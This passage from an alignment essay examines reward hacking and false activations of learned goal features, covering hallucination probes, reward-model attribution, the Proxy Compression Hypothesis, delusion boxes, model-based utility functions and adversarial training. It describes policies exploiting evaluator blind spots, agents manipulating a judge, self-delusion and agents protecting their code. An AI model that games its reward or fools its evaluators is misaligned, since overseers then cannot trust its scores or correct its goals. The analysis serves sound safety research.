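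Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web, labeled the probes' training data. The probes cost about $3,800, whereas Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini directly as the reward for 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, which consists of three parts:

- 10 percentage points came from the trained policy making fewer false claims in the first place.
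- 35 points came from placing the retractions and corrections in the answer as the policy wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
- 13 points came from the retractions and corrections resolving the false claims themselves.

Only 10 points of the 58% reduction remain if the trained policy runs without the probes. Untrained Gemma, with the same monitoring and its corrections placed in the text, already achieved a reduction of roughly 31%. To reach 58%, the system also generated 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim and used the probes to select one. Much of the reduction therefore comes from using the probes while the model writes rather than from optimizing against them.

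Prasad and colleagues took several precautions against false activations. The reward probes ran on the frozen copy, so the policy had to change the text, rather than the representation, to raise its reward. The researchers also multiplied the probe's score by two ratings from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, so an empty sentence like the one that defeated Qwen's reward model should earn very little. They steered training toward a mix of 60% corrections and 40% retractions because retractions are easier.

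The policy also didn't improve by making fewer claims, since it made 63.4 per answer after training and 63.6 before. In a blind comparison, Gemini preferred the policy's answers to the original model's 50.9% of the time, so their general quality was about the same. Results on standard benchmarks barely changed, with the largest drop from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so the evaluation would reward the policy for matching Gemini's errors. The researchers checked many of Gemini's labels by hand to limit this problem.

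Optimization may have worked here, after failing with the process reward models, because training lasted only 360 steps and the original Gemma could already produce many good corrections. The success rate kept rising as the researchers used the probes to select among more of its corrections and retractions, up to 256, so the highest-scoring responses were still good. In the AIME experiments, correct solutions were so rare that training had little good behaviour to reinforce. The ratings for legibility and relevance probably helped too. No experiment separates these explanations, and Prasad and colleagues consider it plausible that further optimization would make it easier for the policy to fool the probes than to learn the intended behaviour.

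### What the score depends on inside the network

Most reward models end with a simple readout, r = w·h + b, where h is the network's final representation and w and b are fixed after training. So the direction w that determines the score is known exactly. Nadaf (2026) uses this direction in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, to investigate which parts of the network produce the score.

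In a transformer, h is the sum of the input's contribution and those of every later component, so r is the sum of these contributions along w, plus b. Splitting r in this way is called linear attribution. In two 8-billion-parameter reward models, the largest contributions nearly always came from the last few layers.

Activation patching tests a component's causal effect. Nadaf replaced a component's activity on the better of two responses with its activity on the worse one, ran the rest of the network again and measured how much the score changed. Attribution was a poor guide to these effects, with a rank correlation between contribution and causal effect of −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. On one pair of responses, a component in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.6 points, while one in the first layer had the largest causal effect, 30.3 points.

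For example, suppose an early layer detects a wrong number and records it in a direction perpendicular to w, and a late layer then lowers the score in response. Attribution assigns the whole effect to the late layer, although the score depends just as much on the early one. The late components in Nadaf's example also had almost no causal effect of their own, perhaps because other paths through the network carried the same information.

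Nadaf patched only one pair of responses for each of three qualities in each model, so the exact correlations mean little. But the result still shows that a designer can know the exact direction of a goal feature without knowing what in the text activates it.

Naming the directions that raise the score doesn't establish what the score responds to either. In one of the models, Nadaf found directions for six concepts by comparing contrasting texts, then added each direction to the representation. The "confidence" and "hedging" directions raised the score by similar amounts, although hedging is roughly the opposite of confidence. This suggests the directions share something their names don't describe. The "agreement" direction raised the score most, yet in two pairs of test texts the model gave lower scores to the versions that flattered the user.

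### Does optimization move toward differences that the score ignores?

Wang and colleagues propose a general explanation for such failures, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. An evaluator compresses all the features that matter for a response's quality, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, into a single number, so some good and bad responses receive the same score. According to the hypothesis, optimization pushes the policy into these blind spots because a high score is easier to reach there. Wang and colleagues describe this as a move into the evaluator's null space, the changes that leave its score the same. They also propose that repeated training can make the blind spots permanent as the policy and the evaluator adapt to each other.

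Like a feature collision, compressing a response into a single score does harm only when it hides or reverses a difference in quality. Compression can't be the whole problem, because the true reward is also a single number for each response.

The claim about the null space is also too strong as it stands, because optimizing the score doesn't favor changes that leave the score the same. As in the earlier example, optimization doesn't change the relative probabilities of responses with tied scores.

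When good and bad responses get the same score, something else has to favour the bad ones for the policy to move toward them. They may be easier to produce reliably, or training may happen to sample them first and reinforce them. Both reasons are plausible in Qwen's case. The starting policy solved almost none of the AIME problems, and a long attempt offers many chances for a mistake, whereas one harmless sentence can get the top score every time. This is the clearest example supporting the hypothesis, because a solution without mistakes and a response without content get the same score.

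Skywork's score failed differently, by responding to a difference that shouldn't have mattered rather than missing one that did. It rose with the trained policy's style and fell when the researchers changed the wording. Wang and colleagues include such cases in their hypothesis as superficial features that survive the compression, but these features aren't in the null space.

Adv-RM's results fit this distinction. Its objective rewards responses that the second reward model scores low, as long as the first model's score stays high. This adds pressure toward the first model's blind spots, which an ordinary score lacks. That may explain why people judged its responses worse much more often than they did responses from excessive training on the score alone.

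*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) provides indirect evidence about what optimization changes first. Du, Tang and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics, using an automatic check of the final answer as the reward, and tracked the same internal features through 13 stages of training. The features that grew most represented arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and other formatting, while some features for problem content weakened. About 86% of the total growth occurred in the first 50 training steps, and improvements in reasoning came later and were smaller.

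To test whether the formatting features caused the early gains, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the untrained model's representation. The share of answers that were correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as after training. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. Optimization therefore improved formatting, the easy part of the reward, first, as the hypothesis predicts. But the reward explicitly required that format, so these gains did not exploit a blind spot, and the reward was a fixed check rather than a learned score.

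Wang and colleagues don't test the hypothesis directly. A researcher could do so by measuring how responses from before and after training differ in properties that people care about, then editing one property at a time to see whether the reward model's score changes. If the null-space claim is right, most of the properties that got worse will have no effect on the score. If the score instead rises when those properties get worse, the reward model has learned a wrong preference. Comparing the reward model's internal representations of the original and edited responses would also show whether to repair the encoder or the readout.

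## Whether an agent would seek false activations of its own goal feature

In the experiments so far, people chose the score, and a search or training process then raised it. The planners minimized a distance that researchers had written down, and the robots and language models changed because training reinforced high-scoring behaviour. An agent that has learned its own goal differs because its goal feature is part of the network that makes its decisions. The vault example did not settle whether an agent that has learned to care about diamonds would put up the picture.

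The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The agent's goal is a learned feature, so it prefers plans whose predicted outcomes activate that feature strongly.
2. It searches for the plan with the highest predicted activation, minus costs.
3. Some of the plans it can consider lead to false activations.
4. One of these comes out ahead of every plan that achieves the intended property.

If all four are true, the agent chooses a false activation.

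The first premise may fail because a trained agent might not score outcomes. The CoinRun agent may have run to the right without predicting where it would end up. A liking for diamonds could also consist of many small rules, such as reaching for a diamond in view or changing a plan slightly to get another diamond. A picture of a diamond might trigger some of these rules, but they don't produce a score that the agent could maximize. The premise fits best when an agent has one network that scores predicted outcomes and a search that compares the scores.

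The second premise is a matter of degree. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 leads to a false activation that outscores everything else, as in the earlier best-of-n example. An agent that considers five plans for each decision then makes the wrong choice in 0.5% of its decisions, and an agent that considers 5,000 plans does so in 99.3%. Considering fewer plans makes errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them. Over 1,000 decisions, the first agent also considers 5,000 plans and will probably make about five wrong choices. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage one wrong choice can do.

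The third premise has the most support. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes an experiment in which extensive testing missed a network's errors. Gilmer and colleagues trained the network to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. It made no errors on 10 million random points. But its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid, and most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short or too long, so the boundary cut through one sphere or the other. The network therefore misclassified some points on the spheres, and a search could find them.

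The fourth premise doesn't require an unusually strong activation. The picture in the vault activated the feature exactly as much as the diamond did, and the agent chose it because it took fewer resources. But that feature responded to the camera image, and an agent's goal may depend on more than the image.

There is very little direct evidence about the argument as a whole. A direct test would need a trained agent whose goal feature has been located inside its network. Researchers would then offer it an easy plan that activates the feature without achieving the property, and check what the agent's own model predicted about that plan. None of the experiments in the previous sections did this. The CoinRun agent had a learned goal, but it did reach the right-hand end of the level. The planners that chose bad plans were minimizing a cost function that researchers had given them. The debate therefore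 relies mostly on thought experiments, comparisons with people and mathematics about idealized agents.

### Fooling later perception or the present evaluation

Suppose an agent considers hanging a picture of a diamond in front of its own camera. The picture would fool the agent's later perception, but the agent must make the choice with its current model, which may correctly predict a picture and an empty vault. If the goal feature depends on this prediction, it stays inactive, and the agent has no reason to hang the picture.

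The agent's present evaluation of a plan is wrong if the predicted outcome activates the feature but the actual outcome would lack the property. For example, the agent might plan to buy a glass replica that its model misclassifies as a diamond. The table shows what happens when both plans are easier than getting a real diamond.

| Plan | Model's prediction | Agent with a goal about future camera images | Agent with a goal about the vault |
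|---|---|---|---|
| Hang up a picture | a picture, no diamond | chooses it | rejects it |
| Buy the replica | a diamond | chooses it | chooses it |

The planners based on latent world models belong in the third column, because a planner that correctly predicted the picture's effect would count it as a success.

The standard formal treatment of fooled perception is the delusion box, which Ring and Orseau introduced in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The box sits between the environment and the agent's sensors, and each of the agent's actions includes a small program that sets how the box changes the next observation. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealized agents, all of which plan perfectly given their beliefs, would use the box.

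The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of the observation, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let p be the probability it gives to the box's existence, and r its average reward without the box. Using the box is worth more than p, and not using it is worth less than pr + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

p > 1/(2 − r).

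With an average reward of 0.5 the threshold is 67%, and with 0.9 it is 91%. Exploration can raise p past either figure.

The goal-seeking agent gets its reward once, when its observations match a description of success, and each step of delay halves the reward's value. If the box can produce matching observations in three steps and the real task takes ten, the agent will use the box once p exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or about 0.8%. The prediction-seeking agent, which gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly, uses the box to produce a monotonous sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because its goal is to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible and the box hides the evidence. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't claim full proofs for all of them.

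An agent that uses the box may still act to protect itself. Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy was then the same as that of an agent that only wants to keep its code intact, because the box supplies full reward as long as the code survives. The goal-seeking agent has to replace what it sees, which makes threats harder to notice, so it might hide or remove them before using the box.

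Three of the four agents use the box because their goals are functions of observations, so this result supports the argument about false activations only for agents with such goals. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list delusion boxes and misspecified reward functions as separate reasons why critics consider reinforcement learning unsafe. A goal about the environment could avoid the delusion box problem and still be misspecified.

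### Goals defined on a model of the environment

*Model-based Utility Functions* describes an agent that does not use the delusion box. Its environment has three on-or-off variables, s, r and v. The agent normally sees s and v, but it can switch on the box and set both readings itself. At each step it makes a guess and scores 1 if the guess matches r, which it never sees. It first learns a model of how the variables change, then calculates its expected score from the model's probabilities for r.

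The variable r always takes the previous value of s, so an agent that keeps watching s can guess correctly every time. In 1% of steps, s departs at random from its usual rule. An agent that leaves the box on can't see these departures, so its guesses gradually become no better than coin tosses. The agent can predict this loss from its model, so it keeps the box off. How the two readings are set affects the score only through the agent's ability to estimate r.

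The same reasoning can lead an agent to pay for information. Suppose a diamond in the vault is worth 10 points, a certified diamond costs 5, and a cheap stone costs 1 but has only a 70% chance of being genuine. An agent with a goal about the vault expects 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 points from the cheap stone and 5 from the certified one. If it can inspect the stone first for half a point, it can buy the stone when it is genuine and the certified diamond when it isn't. It then expects

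0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 = 7.3 points.

It therefore pays for the inspection. If a fake would look the same on camera, an agent with a goal about camera images gets 9 points from the cheap stone whether it is real or fake, so it doesn't pay.

*Model-based Utility Functions* supports its approach with examples, not a theorem about all such agents. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it loses nothing by switching on the box. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. In the example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", which matches r. In a more complicated model, a description might match nothing or the wrong thing.

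An agent could also tamper with itself by making its goal feature permanently active. The paper proves that, under some common assumptions, agents won't choose to modify their utility functions. As with the picture, this is because an agent that judges the change by its current goal gains nothing if the vault stays empty.

All of this protects only against plans whose effects the model predicts correctly. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and using it to dry one's hair. Hibbard argues, correctly, that an agent with an inaccurate model will have serious failures much simpler than self-delusion. The replica in the table is one of these simpler failures, and a search over many plans makes them more likely.

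### Valuing a state and valuing an estimate of it

An agent can only choose by using its own estimates, but it can still pursue something other than high estimates. *The Pointers Problem* explains how. People want others to be happy, not just to look happy to them, and they can hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life even if they will never find out. The essay models such values as a function of latent variables, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person can't observe directly. The person then chooses the action that gives this function the highest expected value.

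Let V be the value of what really happens. An agent of this kind chooses the plan with the highest E[V | plan]. It doesn't try to raise the estimate that it will have later. For an ideal reasoner that remembers its own actions, the two aims can't even come apart, because

E[ E[V | plan, later evidence] | plan ] = E[V | plan].

The average of the agent's possible later estimates equals its present estimate. If it is certain that the camera will be facing a picture, it can't expect to be convinced later that there is a diamond. To fool itself, it would have to forget what it did or calculate its later score without using its memory, as systems do when they recompute a score from each new camera image.

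So an agent can care about diamonds rather than about its beliefs about diamonds. But the designer still needs the agent's concept of "diamond" to refer to the right thing. *The Pointers Problem* asks what, if anything, the variables a person cares about refer to outside that person's model of the world. Some refer to nothing. If a person values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, no state of the world settles whether that value has been satisfied. Other variables may have no exact counterpart in the model of an AI system that is supposed to act on them. The system may make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, and the variables may be undefined if it uses its own.

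The essay also shows how a system could accidentally learn to value a person's estimate. An AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. A genocide is happening in one world, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world too high. When news photographs show mass graves, the person ranks the world low. The system may conclude that mass killings should stay out of the news. This goal fits every answer the person gave, and a perfectly accurate world model wouldn't correct it.

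*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes a design that defines the goal directly over the latent variables. The system trains a world model only to make accurate predictions, identifies a human operator within that model, and infers what the operator values. A candidate utility function gets more weight if it is simple and if few random policies would score as well on it as the operator does. For example, a function that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. It catches up only if the share of random policies that score as well as the operator is 1,024 times smaller for it than for the other function. The system then explicitly searches for actions with high expected utility.

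Such an agent would have no reason to hang up the picture if its model represented the picture correctly. But the proposal lists several ways the inferred goal could be wrong. People may not behave enough like maximizers of any utility function they would endorse, and the method would then find a simple function whose highest-scoring outcomes the operator would reject. The world model might also use concepts so different from human ones that the simplest functions written in those concepts are strange. The system might even infer the goal of the wrong agent, such as a chess program, which pursues a simpler goal than people do and is better at achieving it. Because the design ends in an explicit search, any of these errors could matter a great deal.

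### Must the goal feature withstand the agent's own search?

Some alignment researchers reject the second premise for agents that plan sensibly. They contrast an evaluation-maximizer, which aims only to find the plan with the highest evaluation, with a diamond-seeker, which aims at diamonds and uses evaluations to compare a few plans. An evaluation-maximizer therefore seeks out overrated plans. A simple goal doesn't help much, because a very capable planner that cares only about a judge's opinion of its flower-planting can manipulate the judge instead of planting the flowers well. The design is also wasteful, because one part of the system searches for plans that trick the evaluation while another part tries to detect them.

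They argue that a diamond-seeker doesn't need a goal feature that is correct for every possible plan. It can think about how it plans as well as what it plans. In the earlier best-of-n example, the agent could consider either 44 or 1,000 plans.

| | 44 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the chosen plan | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| Chance that it achieves the property | 94.8% | 36.8% |
| Chance that it activates the feature | 99.1% | nearly 100% |

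An evaluation-maximizer considers 1,000 plans, while a diamond-seeker that knows the second row considers 44, because searching longer would get it fewer diamonds. The diamond-seeker only has to know that its highest scores are often wrong, not which plans are false activations.

This is a good argument against the idea that an agent would hunt for flaws in its own goal. But the agent can calculate the second row only if it has some other way to tell real diamonds from false activations, at least after the fact. If every part of its model treats glass replicas as diamonds, it will mistake the third row for its success rate and prefer the longer search. Thinking about its own planning won't correct this, because it has no way to notice the error.

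Critics therefore reply that the argument resolves the conflict between the two parts of the agent but leaves one between the agent and its designer. The agent pursues diamonds as it understands them, and its concept may differ from the designer's. Where it does, the agent can find an efficient way to reach its goal that the designer sees as exploiting a loophole.

Critics also ask how the agent would learn to value diamonds. If its trainers once mistook convincing pictures for diamonds and rewarded the plan that produced them, the agent may have learned to favour plans that produce pictures. If it learned to value clear, pretty stones, it may later make enormous amounts of quartz. Defenders answer that values don't have to be exact. A collector who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white diamonds both end up with diamonds, and someone who loses one of the many habits that make up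 a liking for candy still likes candy. These examples show that some differences are harmless, but not that training will produce only harmless ones. The agent that makes quartz also learned a value only slightly different from the intended one.

Even a diamond-seeking agent with a nearly correct concept of diamonds can test the limits of that concept in its ordinary work. Suppose the agent runs a diamond factory and finds a process that uses less energy but leaves some impurities in the stones. It has to decide how impure a stone can be and still count as a diamond. It has no wish to fool itself, but each saving in energy gives it a reason to consider stones closer to that limit. If its concept allows too much impurity, a long series of such improvements will tend to lead it to make stones that it wrongly counts as diamonds. The vault's optimizer similarly chose the picture because it took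 fewer resources.

The defenders' point about motive still matters in practice, because an agent that gains nothing from errors will find fewer of them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) makes a related distinction for systems in which one AI model helps train or check another. The main system is more likely to exploit the helper's errors if training optimizes it directly against the helper's output, or if it has become aware of its situation. It is less likely to do so if its goal is largely independent of that output, for instance when the helper only inspects the network for signs of unwanted goals.

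How much protection this gives depends on how much the agent has to think. People fall for scams and invent strange ideologies even though they usually consider only a few plans at a time and don't want to deceive themselves. An AI system that did the intellectual work of a whole society would consider far more plans than one person does. Developers may also face competitors whose systems consider more plans than theirs. The defenders can fairly reply that considering more plans isn't always an advantage, since going past 44 makes results worse in the example above. But a competitor's system with a more accurate goal feature could benefit from considering more, so the feature's accuracy still matters even for agents that plan sensibly.

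Despite these objections, an agent that judges plans by their predicted effects has no motive to seek false activations that it would recognize as false. This doesn't show that its goal feature doesn't need to be robust, because the agent can still choose false activations that its own model classifies as successes.

### The argument from generated faces

A more optimistic argument is that networks may be able to learn human values from examples, since they can learn something as complicated as a face that way. Early writers on AI safety worried that a description of human values might leave out one essential thing and that the result would be disastrous. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* cites Katja Grace's observation that image generators easily produce realistic human faces. They don't leave out the nostrils, as a programmer writing rules for drawing faces might.

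The usual reply is that a generator samples from a distribution that resembles its training images instead of searching for the image with the highest face score. An optimizer that maximizes a face classifier's output can produce something quite different, like the optimized images that activated a feature without its usual cause. If a planner uses a score to choose among a huge number of plans, the score has to remain accurate for the highest-scoring plans, and the quality of generated faces is no evidence that it will.

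But a planner could also work like a generator. It could start with a model of plausible plans and draw from those that are likely to be good, instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. By Bayes' rule, a plan x then has the probability

p(x | good) = p(x) · p(good | x) / p(good).

Since p(good | x) is at most 1, no plan becomes more than 1/p(good) times as likely as before, the same kind of limit a quantilizer provides. If 10% of plans achieve the property, 0.1% are false activations, and the classifier accepts both kinds, the planner chooses a false activation about 1% of the time.

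This works because good outcomes were already common, as faces are in the training data of face generators. If only one plan in a million achieved the property and one in 1,000 was a false activation, the same method would succeed about 0.1% of the time. The faces argument is therefore encouraging for tasks that resemble what people already do, but much less so for a cure or an invention that nobody has come close to.

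The argument also doesn't establish what a network will pursue, because it concerns only what the network can represent. A model can contain an excellent concept of a diamond while the agent's choices depend on a cruder one. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* says that having the right concept is necessary for doing the right thing but may not be sufficient.

### Can training remove the errors?

If an agent may choose false activations without meaning to, its designer would want to find and remove them first. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 disagreement about whether adversarial training could do this. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expected functions learned by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that a powerful intelligence could find and that more computing power alone wouldn't remove. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work with enough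 model capacity and data.

The essay tentatively favours Christiano's view because of two image experiments. In the first, Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. Attacks on it had to make changes that mean something to people, such as removing part of the loop of a 9 so that it looked like a 7 or a 4. In the second, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained photo classifiers to withstand changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. On this scale, two typical photographs are about 130 apart. The attacks also changed what people saw when they viewed the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of size 30 had no effect on people.

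So the robust classifiers had come closer to human perception, and people shared some of their remaining weaknesses. This is better evidence for the optimistic view than a high accuracy score would be. It also means people can misjudge an image after a fairly small change to it, which matters because people supply the training labels.

A comment published with the essay raises the further objection that adversarial training requires a description of what the attacker can do and a correct label for each attacked input. With photographs, the researcher changes an image slightly and assumes the label stays the same. An agent's plan can change the world in almost any way, so the researcher can't copy the label from a nearby example and has to determine whether the property holds in the new outcome.

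A designer who wants to train an agent not to pursue false activations, but can't safely let it carry out dangerous plans, could use a model to predict each plan's outcome and have a judge look for failures using only the prediction. If a plan swaps the diamond for a replica and the predicted video looks normal, the judge approves the plan, and training teaches the agent that such plans are good. Let L(s) be the judge's label for outcome s, and let P(s) be 1 if s has the intended property and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the goal feature toward L rather than P, so it removes the false activations that the judge can recognize and leaves those where L(s) = 1 but P(s) = 0.

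Suppose the judge recognizes 99% of false activations and training removes all of those. If one plan in 1,000 was a false activation before training, about one in 100,000 is afterward. Best-of-n then needs about 100 times as many samples to find one. But the judge can't detect any of the false activations that remain, so further rounds of training with the same judge won't remove them.

This has led some people to claim that adversarial training against a wrong goal is as hard as eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to truthfully report what it knows about outcomes that people can't check. The claim is nearly right if the training has to succeed completely. If training produced a goal feature that was active exactly when a diamond was in the vault, for every outcome the model could predict, the designer could use that feature as the report. A method that always produced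 such features, in a form the designer could read, would solve the reporting problem for the properties it was trained on.

But the feature may only have to be right about plans that the agent can carry out and is likely to consider. In a simulator, the designer can look up the position of every object, as Luo and colleagues did with the drawers. In a real vault, someone can often open the door after a harmless trial and test the stone. Because the designer can check the outcome in such cases, adversarial training doesn't require a solution to the reporting problem. It does require one when the outcome is too dangerous to try or too complicated for people to judge even afterwards.
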